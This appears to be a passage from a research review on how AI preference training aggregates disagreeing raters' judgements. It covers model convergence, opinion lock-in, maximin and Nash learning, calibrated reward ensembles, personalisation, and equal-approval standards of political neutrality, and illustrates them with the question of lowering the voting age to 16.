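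Preference collapse narrows the answers of one model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Artificial Hivemind* that different companies' models narrow in similar directions, so having many models on the market may not restore the range. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, chose 100, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. A program then scored how similar the answers were, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for unrelated requests. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

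Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request are similar partly because they share a topic and a format. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas and found that these also typically had a similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team measured how similar people's answers to the same request would be.

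The re-evaluation also contains evidence that models give similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compared it to a river in 80.5% of their answers. The figure was 90.2% in the original team's data. Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced some of the least varied answers. They found that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, but a user has to suspect that something is missing before asking for it.

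Evidence about values, which bear more directly on contested questions than metaphors do, is more mixed. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had ten models respond to 3,000 everyday dilemmas and compared their averages for ten broad values. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, but the models correlated almost as highly with the average of 47 people. Two models could also disagree about many individual dilemmas and still have matching averages.

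*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3% of models scored as economically left-wing and socially liberal on a political questionnaire, and work in which Chinese models favoured centralised government more than Western ones did. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that different companies' models differ systematically in the relative weight they give to values such as care, loyalty and authority. Hewitt and colleagues compared models' influence on users most directly. The six models they tested, including xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1, did not differ significantly overall in how they changed opinions, even though participants rated some as much more enjoyable or accurate than others.

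*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes the similarity to shared designs, the same pretraining task and overlapping fine-tuning methods. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but one of their findings may help explain the similarity. They collected 25 human judgements of each answer or pair of answers, and reward models matched these judgements less well when people disagreed or liked several answers about equally. If a reward model scores one of several equally popular answers above the others, training on its scores will remove variety that no rater objected to.

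Companies would have a reason to differ if users chose assistants for their politics. Suppose 60% of users want the case for votes at 16, 40% want the case against, and one company already offers the case for. A second company can expect to win 30% of users if it offers the same answer, but could win 40% if it offers the case against. However, participants in Kirk and colleagues' PRISM study cared far less about value alignment than about accuracy, fluency and helpfulness. Most users may therefore choose the assistant that writes the best code or emails and accept whatever it says about the voting age. Even if companies did offer different answers, someone who uses only one assistant would not benefit from the variety.

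### When a model's answers shape its next training data

Approval data can become less independent of the models it helps train over time. A model's answers may influence users, whose writing and ratings are then used to train the next model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can entrench beliefs until alternatives become marginal or disappear, a state they call lock-in.

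Their mathematical model has one AI system and $N-1$ users, all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, users make their own observations and report their beliefs to the system, which combines the reports and sends back a summary. The users treat this summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The next summary then picks up their inflated confidence. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the system gives to each user's stated confidence, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives to the system's, where 1 means full trust. The group becomes permanently convinced of a wrong value if

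$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, trust weights just above 0.1 are enough for the group to miss the truth. Below that threshold, everyone eventually reaches it. A very large public does not automatically cross the threshold, because people may trust a report less when it summarises more opinions, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. The users in their model also never talk to one another. The theory assumes there is a true value for the group to find, and there may not be one for the voting age. Only the predicted loss of variety in opinions carries over to contested questions.

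Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in text. They had a small OpenAI model play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and had the same model play an authority that summarised those opinions and reported back. By the end of 200 rounds on a topic such as population decline, the simulated people had drifted to nearly the same position, usually close to one extreme. The simulation shows that the loop can occur when language models play every role, but real people may change their minds less readily than a model instructed to trust an authority.

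For evidence from actual users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over a year on a mirror site of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

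These results are compatible with the loop, but they measure which subjects people raised, not what they believed. People may also use a new version for different tasks for reasons unrelated to its training data. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know what caused the drops.

### Same-sex marriage and retraining

A model fitted to majority approval in the United States would have given different answers on same-sex marriage depending on when it was fitted. According to Gallup figures in Fortune (2026), 27% of adults supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996. Gallup first found majority support in 2011, at 53%. Star Observer's *Support For Same-Sex Marriage Drops In The US After Years Of Growth* reports that support was 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in May 2026.

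Suppose a developer had trained a model on a perfect sample of the public in each of these years. Before this training, the model argues for legal same-sex marriage half the time and against it half the time. Everyone who does not support legalisation prefers the answer against it. With $\beta = 10$, a realistic strength of optimisation, the training formula gives these results.

| Year | Adults in favour | Answers in favour |
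|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 2011 | 53% | 77% |
| 2022–2023 | 71% | 99.99% |
| 2026 | 65% | 99.8% |

In 1996 the model would have argued against same-sex marriage almost every time. Regular retraining would have corrected this once opinion had changed. As support rose from 45% to 55%, the share of answers in favour would have risen from 12% to 88%, though the arguments on each side might not have changed.

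Retraining would not have helped a user in the 1990s who wanted to know why anyone supported same-sex marriage, because the model would not have regularly given those arguments until about half the country supported it too. Nor would retraining have protected opponents once they became the minority. Only 37% of Republicans supported same-sex marriage in 2026, and the model would have argued against the rest in nearly every answer. Retraining also could not have shown which majority was right.

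This history is also not evidence that such a model would have slowed the change, because the change happened without one. Between 1996 and 2011, support rose by about 1.7 points a year. If assistants had pulled opinion back towards the majority's view by one point a year, support would have reached half about 18 years later. The one-point figure is invented, and no study has measured a yearly effect. But if such a pull existed, each new round of approval data would partly reflect the model's own influence, and the model would be retrained on data that made the old answer look more popular than it would have been without that influence.

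### Mistaking one answer for a settled question

Users may also conclude from a single confident answer that there is little left to dispute. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls this an illusion of neutrality and consensus. It cites studies in which people regarded AI systems as more objective than humans, and argues that an encyclopaedic tone and frequent mentions of "research" strengthen that impression. This account is plausible, but the paper did not test it experimentally.

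In experiments with several AI agents, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people changed their opinions faster and became more confident when the agents agreed. This effect was stronger for questions of fact than for questions of value, and a single dissenting agent tended to delay the effect. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an earlier study of social issues in which people did not seem to treat agreement between AI agents as a sign of reliability. Agreement between assistants may therefore mislead people less on the voting age, a question of value, than on turnout, a question of fact.

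It can still mislead them. Someone who asks three assistants the voting-age question and gets F each time may think the assistants reached that answer independently. If the three models learned from similar text and similar raters, the second and third answers add little evidence. None of these studies measured false consensus in the strict sense, because none asked people to estimate how many others shared the view they had just read.

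### The case for shared answers

Some uniformity is useful. Two neighbours who argue about the voting age will have a more productive discussion if their assistants give them the same turnout figures. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that developers want consistent behaviour where safety is at stake, since a model that refuses to help with a weapon only nine times out of ten has failed. Influence on opinion can also benefit people. The shifts in Hewitt and colleagues' study resembled those that follow informed discussion, although the researchers warn that the causes may differ. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI-generated text reduced political polarisation, an effect that Hewitt and colleagues did not find.

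Newspapers and schools have also long standardised opinion. Fisher and colleagues cite research showing that biased newspapers and broadcasters influence their audiences. A national curriculum gives millions of children the same account of their country's history. An objection to chatbots based only on their influencing many people at once would also apply to textbooks.

The comparison is fair on reach, but the public has better ways to respond to the older institutions. Newspaper readers often know a paper's politics and can buy a rival with different ones. Parents and political parties can read a curriculum and campaign to change it. A chatbot's default answer appears in millions of private conversations, and nobody outside the company can look up the text or learn whose approval produced it. The default may also be less widely shared than it seems. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* reports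 that models' values tend to resemble those of the United States and Protestant, English-speaking countries in Europe, so a user in Malaysia may be getting answers that reflect agreement in another country.

The benefits of sharing also apply more to facts than to conclusions. The two neighbours need the same turnout figures without needing the same opinion about votes at 16. The balanced answer B gives them both the figures and the case for each side, with no verdict to adopt. But GPT-4o moved opinion on feminism even without an assigned stance, so a developer cannot assume that an answer is balanced just because nobody told the model to take a side.

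## Training methods that keep disagreement

A developer who doesn't want every user to read the same argument about the voting age can change how training turns raters' judgements into answers. Researchers have tried keeping a separate score for each group of raters, comparing answers against each other instead of scoring them, combining several reward models, tailoring answers to the user, and asking each rater for more than one choice. These methods can produce different answers from the same raters' judgements, so choosing among them is partly a political decision.

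### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train one reward model per group of raters and then improve the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \Big\{ \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big) \Big\}$$

where $r_u$ is the score from the reward model of group $u$. This is maximin training, since it maximises a minimum. It applies the Rawlsian setting that Bakker and colleagues used to select finished statements, but here the rule changes the model itself.

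Suppose 80% of the public favour votes at 16 and 20% oppose them, and the two groups value the three answers as follows.

| Answer | Large group (80%) | Small group (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (for) | 1.0 | 0.1 | **0.82** | 0.1 |
| B (balanced) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | **0.6** |
| A (against) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.3 |

An average weighted by group size picks F. Maximin picks B, which scores 0.3 lower than F with each member of the large group and 0.5 higher with each member of the small group. It would still pick B if the small group were 2% of the public, because the rule ignores group size. Mixing answers can raise the lowest group score slightly more. Ignoring the penalty, a model that gives B six times in seven and A once in seven scores 0.64 with both groups, so a maximin model may sometimes give the answer that 80% of people like least.

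Chakraborty and colleagues infer groups of raters from the raters' choices, because the groups aren't known in advance. They fix the number of reward models, assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, refit each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeat until the groups stop changing.

The first test of maximin training used film reviews written by GPT-2, with 80% of the preference data favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. A single pooled reward model produced positive but wordy reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This compromise was easy to find because the two preferences were compatible, whereas no answer can both support and oppose letting 16-year-olds vote.

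In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a pooled reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, accuracy was 72% for the larger group and 42% for the smaller, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then used GPT-4 to compare trained versions of Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with the original. GPT-4 chose the maximin version's answers over the original's 57.5% of the time when applying the first group's preferences and 60% when applying the second's. For the version trained on the ten-to-one data, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%.

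However, the maximin model appears to have learned from two equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with ordinary training on equal groups, which scored 56% and 52%. Across three pairs of groups, maximin raised the lower of the two scores by between 0.8 and 5.5 points compared with that training. The test had 50 prompts, so one prompt is worth two points. The evidence that pooling hurts an outnumbered group is therefore stronger than the evidence that maximin is the best remedy. *MPO* (2025) also notes that competing objectives make the training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

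Maximin compares scores across people, as the Rawlsian setting for group statements does, but choices between pairs of answers don't put those scores on a common scale.

The most serious objection is that whoever defines the groups decides who can block an answer. Suppose the developer treats 1% of the public as a third group, whose members value F at 0, B at 0.2 and A at 0.5. The lowest scores are now 0 for F, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for A. If the developer has to pick a single answer, maximin picks A, which has about half of F's average value. The 1% could block the other two answers only because the developer counted them as a group. Leaving the grouping to an algorithm doesn't remove this choice. With two reward models, as in the larger test, the algorithm would have to put these people in one of the bigger groups, where their view would carry almost no weight. A developer who uses maximin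 therefore needs a public rule for which groups count, and a way to notice when a group exaggerates its dissatisfaction.

A softer rule gives poorly served groups more weight without letting the worst-served one decide alone. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four ways of combining group scores: the lowest, the average, the highest, and an adaptive rule that favours groups with low scores so far. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2B to predict how people in different countries answer Pew survey questions, treating each country as a group. The training was federated, meaning each group's data stayed with the group and only scores went to a central server.

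Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, but their detailed results give it only a small advantage. In one test the model had to rank the options of each question, and its reward depended on how many it put in the right position. The adaptive rule had the best average score, 0.61 against 0.58 for plain averaging. For the worst-served country, plain averaging scored highest, at 0.47 against 0.45 for the adaptive rule and 0.44 for the lowest-score rule (maximin). On several other measures the four rules scored almost the same. One reason may be that the adaptive rule switches to plain averaging whenever the groups' scores are similar. The researchers also concede that answers to these survey questions may be unusually easy to reconcile. Neither their experiment nor Bakker and colleagues' experiment with small groups gives evidence that a rule designed to protect the worst-off reliably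 does so.

### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Nash learning from human feedback uses only the share of raters who prefer each answer to each alternative. It does not divide raters into groups or convert those shares into a single score per answer.

The method treats the choice of an answer as a game. Two players each submit an answer, or a set of probabilities for drawing one. A randomly chosen rater compares the two answers, and the player whose answer the rater prefers wins. Write $M(y,z)$ for the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the share who prefer $z$ to $y$. The target of training is the strategy that does best against its strongest opponent:

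$$p^{*} \in \arg\max_{p}\, \min_{q}\, \sum_{y,z} p(y)\, q(z)\, M(y,z)$$

Social choice theorists call $p^{*}$ a maximal lottery. No other strategy beats it on average. There are too many possible answers to solve the game directly, so developers approximate the solution by self-play. They train the model to beat answers from its earlier versions, and a second model predicts which answer raters would prefer.

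The lottery is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example, where F beats B and B beats A by 70 to 30 but A beats F by 60 to 40, the maximal lottery gives F in 40% of runs, B in 20% and A in 40%. Each answer wins as often as it loses against that mixture.

Exact copies don't distort the result either. If A has two wordings that raters like equally well, the two share A's 40%, whereas under Borda's rule the extra copy made B the winner. Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that near-copies can still change the lottery, however close they are to the original. For example, a rewording of A that 51% of raters prefer to the original would take all of A's share. Readers would hardly notice that change, because the case against votes at 16 would appear as often as before.

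When majority votes between answers don't form a circle, one answer usually beats every rival, and Nash learning without a penalty gives that answer every time instead of using a lottery. Suppose again that 55 raters rank the answers F, B, A and 45 rank them B, A, F. The pooled reward model puts B first, but Nash learning always gives F, although 45 of the 100 raters like F least. "Training toward the majority" therefore describes Nash learning better than it describes ordinary RLHF.

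*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes a similar point using two nearly tied answers, F and A. If 50.1% of raters prefer F, both RLHF and Nash learning produce a model that always answers F, and a tiny shift in opinion would switch every answer to A. The paper instead proposes training the model to give each answer in proportion to the share of the population that prefers it.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the result less one-sided. If the starting model gives F and A equally often and 60% of raters prefer F, the solution of the game gives F in 73% of runs with a penalty weight of 0.1, and in more than 99.99% with a weight of 0.01. As with RLHF, how often the model gives the minority's answer depends on the penalty weight, which developers choose for other reasons.

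The main argument for Nash learning is that it achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues showed to be possible. Halpern and colleagues note that this holds for any starting model and any penalty strength. But the guarantee covers only the average over the whole population, so a model can meet it while never giving a minority the answer its members prefer.

### Several reward models and a draw

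Some of the survey's authors have proposed a method that aims at the raters' split directly. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, whose disagreements match the raters' disagreements. If reward model $j$ has weight $w_j$, and the weights add up to 1, then for each pair of answers they want

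$$\sum_{j} w_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(z)\big] \;\approx\; \text{share of raters who prefer } y \text{ to } z$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the left side adds up the weights of the reward models that score $y$ higher. An ensemble that comes close to satisfying the equation on average is called pairwise calibrated. The developer can then train one language model on each reward model and randomly pick one to answer each request, using the weights as probabilities.

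Two reward models, weighted 0.55 and 0.45, are enough to reproduce the split between the 55 raters who rank the answers F, B, A and the 45 who rank them B, A, F. With these same raters and a starting model that gives each answer equally often, the methods produce very different output.

| Method | F | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model, $\beta = 10$ | under 1% | over 99% | almost 0% |
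| Preference matching on the pooled scores | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| Nash learning without a penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Two calibrated reward models and a draw | 55% | 45% | 0% |

Only the last row matches the raters' first choices.

Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, but Halpern and colleagues prove that a small one can come close. Their procedure fits the first reward model to the raters' vote shares, fits each additional model to the remaining error, and then readjusts the weights. They tested it on four sets of comparisons, three with human raters and one with scores from other models. In all four, an ensemble of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model could, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

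That benchmark is less demanding than it sounds. The researchers treated a single reward model as giving all its weight to the answer it scored higher, although a Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60-40 split. They also had the reward models rank existing answers, some to controversial prompts from PRISM, and found that the rankings differed. They did not fine-tune a language model on each reward model, so the test shows that the ensembles contain different preferences but not that trained models would argue for different positions.

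The vote shares also don't fully determine how raters rank the answers. Suppose every pair of answers splits the raters 50-50. Half of them may rank the answers F, B, A and half A, B, F, so that nobody puts B first. Or half may rank them B, F, A and half A, F, B, so that half the raters put B first. An ensemble built on either set of rankings fits the data perfectly, but the first never returns B and the second returns it in half of all runs. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairs alone can't settle such questions.

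They also prove that a developer can remove outliers, meaning reward models that disagree with the raters far more often than necessary, without losing much calibration. This would help exclude a reward model that favours abuse. But the measure counts how many people disagree, regardless of their reasons. If raters split 80 to 20 on every pair, the minority's reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater four times as often as the majority's, and a cut-off at three times would remove it. On a contested question, the developer would have to check what a reward model favours before discarding it.

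### Whether one user should get an answer by lot

The draw benefits a population by limiting the shift in average opinion and keeping both arguments in circulation. If each reader moves 0.4 points towards the view they read, as in the earlier example, but 60% read F and 40% read A, average opinion moves by only 0.08 points.

A user who asks once reads only F or A, can't tell that a draw took place, and may take the result for the assistant's considered answer. Someone who asks again next week may get the opposite answer in the same confident tone. The draw is also least helpful to people who haven't yet formed an opinion, since they most need both arguments.

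Lotteries are a fair way to allocate things that people can't share, such as a single place at a popular school. A model doesn't need a lottery to choose between arguments about the voting age, because it can give both in one reply. Telling the user that it picked a side at random would make the choice honest, but a model that can mention the other answer can usually just give it. A random choice is easier to defend when the task calls for one-sided answers, such as when a teacher asks for 30 practice speeches to hand out to a class or a researcher wants to simulate a survey.

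Halpern and colleagues largely agree. They recommend random selection mainly for creative work and say that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer. They also describe using an ensemble to show or merge the answers of all its language models, or choosing the model that fits the user's request.

### Answers fitted to a group or a person

A random draw can give each answer in the right proportion but to the wrong people. In the example with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, only about half of users would receive the answer they rank first. A model given each user's group could give everyone their first choice without changing the proportions.

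In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to overlapping groups of users. A user may belong to several groups at once, by age and by region for example, and ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, too many to train for separately. Their algorithm keeps one set of answer probabilities per group and blends the sets for all the groups a user belongs to. They prove that Nash learning's guarantee for the whole population then holds for every listed group, if the data include enough people from each.

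A test of the method used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person. Each training method had to keep its probabilities fairly close to an even mix. Each group's loss was measured as the ratio of the satisfaction its best fixed mix could have provided to the satisfaction it actually got, so 1 means no loss. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 with group-specific answers and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random did better than Nash learning, at 1.12, because Nash learning improved the population's average but made several groups worse off.

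In a second test, a language model rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 different kinds of reader. The ratios were 1.07 and 1.36, which are substantial gains in fit. However, Brodkey and colleagues call both studies exploratory. They chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, and neither study concerned politics.

Personalised reward models go further and predict the preferences of one user. Nobody can collect enough comparisons to train a separate reward model for each person, so researchers usually assume that everyone's preferences combine a few shared components:

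$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{ik}\, r_k(x,y)$$

Here $r_k$ is a component that all users share and $w_{ik}$ is its weight for person $i$. One component might reward answers that favour reform and another answers that set out both sides. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that a handful of a user's choices can then be enough to estimate the weights. The user doesn't need to write down an opinion, unlike with Bakker and colleagues' opinion-conditioned reward model. Someone who preferred balanced answers about taxes and abortion would probably receive B on the voting age.

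Such guesses are often wrong when the developer knows only a user's age or background. If 60% of people under 25 favour votes at 16 and the model gives F to all of them, 40% get a case they reject. Halpern and colleagues note that demographic traits explain only part of the variation in preferences, and that raters who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Telling an ordinary model to adopt a group's perspective is not a safe substitute because it often produces stereotypes.

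Correctly guessing which side a user is on can do more harm than guessing wrong. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, each of which values only its own answer. Any policy that treats all users alike gives an average satisfaction of 0.5, while giving each group its own answer raises the average to 1. The result is perfect by this measure, but no user has read an argument against the view they already held. Better data would not prevent this, because the users in the example do prefer their own side's answer.

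Predicting what a person wants to read about the voting age also raises a privacy problem, because the developer has to store or infer something close to that person's political opinions. Federated training keeps the raw data away from the central server, but the scores can still reveal the opinion. A high score for F and a low one for A reveal little about any one person when they come from a whole country, as in Srewa and colleagues' experiment, but a great deal when they come from one person's phone.

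Researchers have therefore proposed bounds on personalisation. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly for this reason, so a user can choose among a few broad perspectives but can't get one tailored to them. *Personalisation within Bounds*, a 2023 paper by Kirk, Vidgen and others, proposes that users adjust a model only within limits set by law and by its provider. Another sensible bound would be to let a model learn a user's preferred length, language and level of detail from past behaviour, but have it argue for one political side only when the user asks. The developer would then not need to infer anyone's politics.

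Personalisation doesn't help when one decision has to apply to everybody, such as whether a website should remove a comment that insults 16-year-olds who want the vote. Gordon and colleagues (2022) developed *Jury Learning* for such cases. It learns to predict how each rater would judge a text. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance one in which half the members belong to the group the comment insults, and the system combines the predicted verdicts of raters who fit the description. When the researchers asked practitioners to compose juries for online comments, these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

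Jury learning judges text rather than writing it, though a developer could use a jury to score F, A and B. Anyone can see who sits on the jury and object, whereas a pooled reward model hides the choice of whose judgments count. But the jurors' judgments are still predictions, which are likely to be least reliable for people with few counterparts in the data. The jury's composition can also decide the outcome. If supporters and opponents of votes at 16 judged every comment by which side it took, a jury of seven supporters and five opponents would always side with the supporters.

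### Asking each rater for more

Several of these methods have to guess at facts that raters could supply. One comparison per rater can't distinguish 100 torn raters, who each pick F six times in ten, from 60 raters who always pick F and 40 who always pick A. Having each rater compare two different pairs, each with one version of F and one of A, could help distinguish them.

| The rater's two choices | All 100 raters are torn | 60 firmly for, 40 firmly against |
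|---|---|---|
| F both times | 36 | 60 |
| A both times | 16 | 40 |
| One of each | 48 | 0 |

Halpern and colleagues' survey cites two proofs that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which kinds of rater a population contains and in what proportions. Another proof reaches a similar conclusion for raters who pick the best of three answers. Collecting this information may take little extra effort, since a rater who judges hundreds of pairs already supplies it. The developer only has to record which choices came from the same person.

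This information lets a developer pursue goals that they cannot pursue with single comparisons. Suppose everyone values B at 2, while half the public values F at 3 and the other half values it at 1. Both options average 2. If a developer multiplies the two groups' values instead, B scores 4 and F scores 3, but the developer can do this only after learning that opinions of F are split.

Raters can also judge each answer separately and briefly justify each verdict, as they did in Chua and colleagues' Malaysian study. A justification can show whether a rater rejected F because it misstated the turnout figures or because they oppose voting at 16, and the developer should treat these objections differently.

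Even with a complete record of who prefers what, a developer would still have to choose a rule for handling disagreement. Maximin could select B, Nash learning could select F, and a random draw could select either. But the developer would know which groups each rule affects and how, so outsiders could examine that choice.

### What developers are known to use

None of the studies of maximin training, Nash learning, calibrated ensembles or group-specific answers described here reports that a commercial assistant uses its method, and no major developer appears to have announced such use by October 2026. The lack of such reports is weak evidence about whether commercial assistants use these methods, although many developers are known to train on majority labels.

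Personalisation is the partial exception because, as Brodkey and colleagues point out, assistants with user accounts, such as ChatGPT, already take account of custom instructions, settings and remembered conversations. These features add text to the same model's input and don't require a personal reward model. Even so, a user who has mentioned campaigning for votes at 16 may get a different answer from one who hasn't, and the concerns about echoing and privacy apply whether the difference comes from training or from memory.

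The most relevant evidence for choosing between these methods is also missing. The experiments covered film reviews, coffee, survey predictions and general chatbot requests, and often used GPT-4 or another model in place of people. A direct test would train models with the different methods on judgements from the same few hundred people, who disagree on questions such as the voting age, and have both sides rate the answers.

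## Balanced answers and approval from both sides

Developers can use ratings from both sides to compare training methods, but they can also require every answer to win approval from both sides. This requirement suits an assistant that gives everyone the same reply and cannot know which side a user is on. A balanced reply like B is the obvious candidate for meeting it.

### Neutrality, balance and even-handedness

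Companies and critics use "neutral", "balanced" and "even-handed" interchangeably for this aim, but the words have different meanings. An answer is neutral if it takes no side on the disputed question. It is balanced if it states each main view fairly and gives each a fair share of the space. A model is even-handed if it treats opposing requests alike.

Refusing to discuss the voting age is neutral but not balanced. Endorsing a compromise is not neutral, because a political moderate's positions are positions too, as Wikipedia co-founder Sanger points out. Someone who says "the voting age should be 17" is taking a side, even though it lies between the other two.

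Researchers can test whether a model is even-handed by giving it a pair of mirrored requests, such as "Write a speech for lowering the voting age to 16" and "Write a speech against lowering the voting age to 16". An even-handed model writes both speeches equally well and with similar caveats, although each speech is one-sided. If the model writes a rousing speech for the change but answers the other request with a two-sided essay, it is not even-handed, even though the essay would seem fine to someone who saw only that response.

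In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for an attack on Christianity, and it produced a critique under ten headings. When they asked for the same attack on Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", offered some narrower criticisms and repeatedly reminded the reader that Muslims differ from one another.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be completely neutral, because bias enters through training data, algorithms and conversations with users, and people judge neutrality differently. They think developers can still approximate neutrality. Developers would need a way to measure how close a model comes, such as a survey.

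### Equal approval

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes that as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that this percentage should be the same for each side. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

Suppose 60 people are on the left of an issue and 40 are on the right.

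| Answer | Left side approves | Right side approves | Total approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% (54 people) | 30% (12 people) | **66** |
| Y | 60% (36 people) | 60% (24 people) | 60 |

A developer who maximizes the number of people who approve picks X, while one who wants equal approval from both sides picks Y. The sizes of the two sides affect only the first developer's choice, so the second would still pick Y if the right side had four members.

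Equality alone would be too easy to achieve, since an empty answer might get 20% from each side. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore begin by discarding any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. Economists call the remaining set, $\mathcal{P}$, the Pareto frontier. If $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ are the two sides' approval of answer $y$, the standard selects

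$$y^{*} = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \big|\,s_1(y) - s_2(y)\,\big|$$

If small wording changes can shift approval smoothly between the sides, this answer also gets the highest possible approval from the less satisfied side, so the rule resembles maximin training.

Requiring equal approval can sacrifice just as much approval overall. Suppose 85% of the left and 57.5% of the right approve of a third answer. Compared with Y, it pleases 15 more people on the left and one fewer on the right, yet the equal-approval standard still selects Y. Stray presents the standard as a default for cases where nobody has more specific knowledge, and Stray and colleagues allow for other kinds of balance. A gap in approval can also have causes unrelated to the answer. If one side distrusts AI in general, it will approve of every answer less often, and a developer who insists on equal approval will tilt the text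 towards that side to compensate.

The wording of the survey question also matters. Someone who opposes letting 16-year-olds vote can say that B fairly includes their view without agreeing with the other half of B, so a yes to Stray's question requires much less than agreement.

A simpler standard would require a model to leave political opinions unchanged. Stray rejects this standard because people sometimes should change their minds. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote, but the model would then have to hide good arguments or argue people back to where they started. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which conversations with several models increased support for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. In Stray's view, the shift alone does not prove bias, because the models might have persuaded people with good arguments or by leaving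 out important ones.

### How both sides rate a balanced answer

Stray and colleagues tested equal approval on 20 American disputes about values, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected eight answers to each. Five were ordinary replies from five companies' models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one from each side's perspective, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence on the trade-offs. Each of 7,434 Americans gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

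The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing with "I approve of this AI response" and 0.75 means agreeing.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary reply | 0.64 | 0.70 |
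| Gemini, ordinary reply | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary reply | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Each side's approval of the balanced answer was only about six points lower than its approval of an answer giving its own view, and the balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Equal approval isn't enough on its own. The two sides approved of Grok's ordinary replies almost equally, but on 19 issues another answer got higher approval from one side without lowering the other's.

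These averages also suggest that majority approval and equal approval conflict less often than the example of X and Y implies. If 60% of the public are on the liberal side, the balanced answer scores 0.69 on average and the one-sided liberal answer 0.64. The one-sided answer would score higher only if the liberal side made up more than about 78% of the public, and the same threshold applies to the conservative side.

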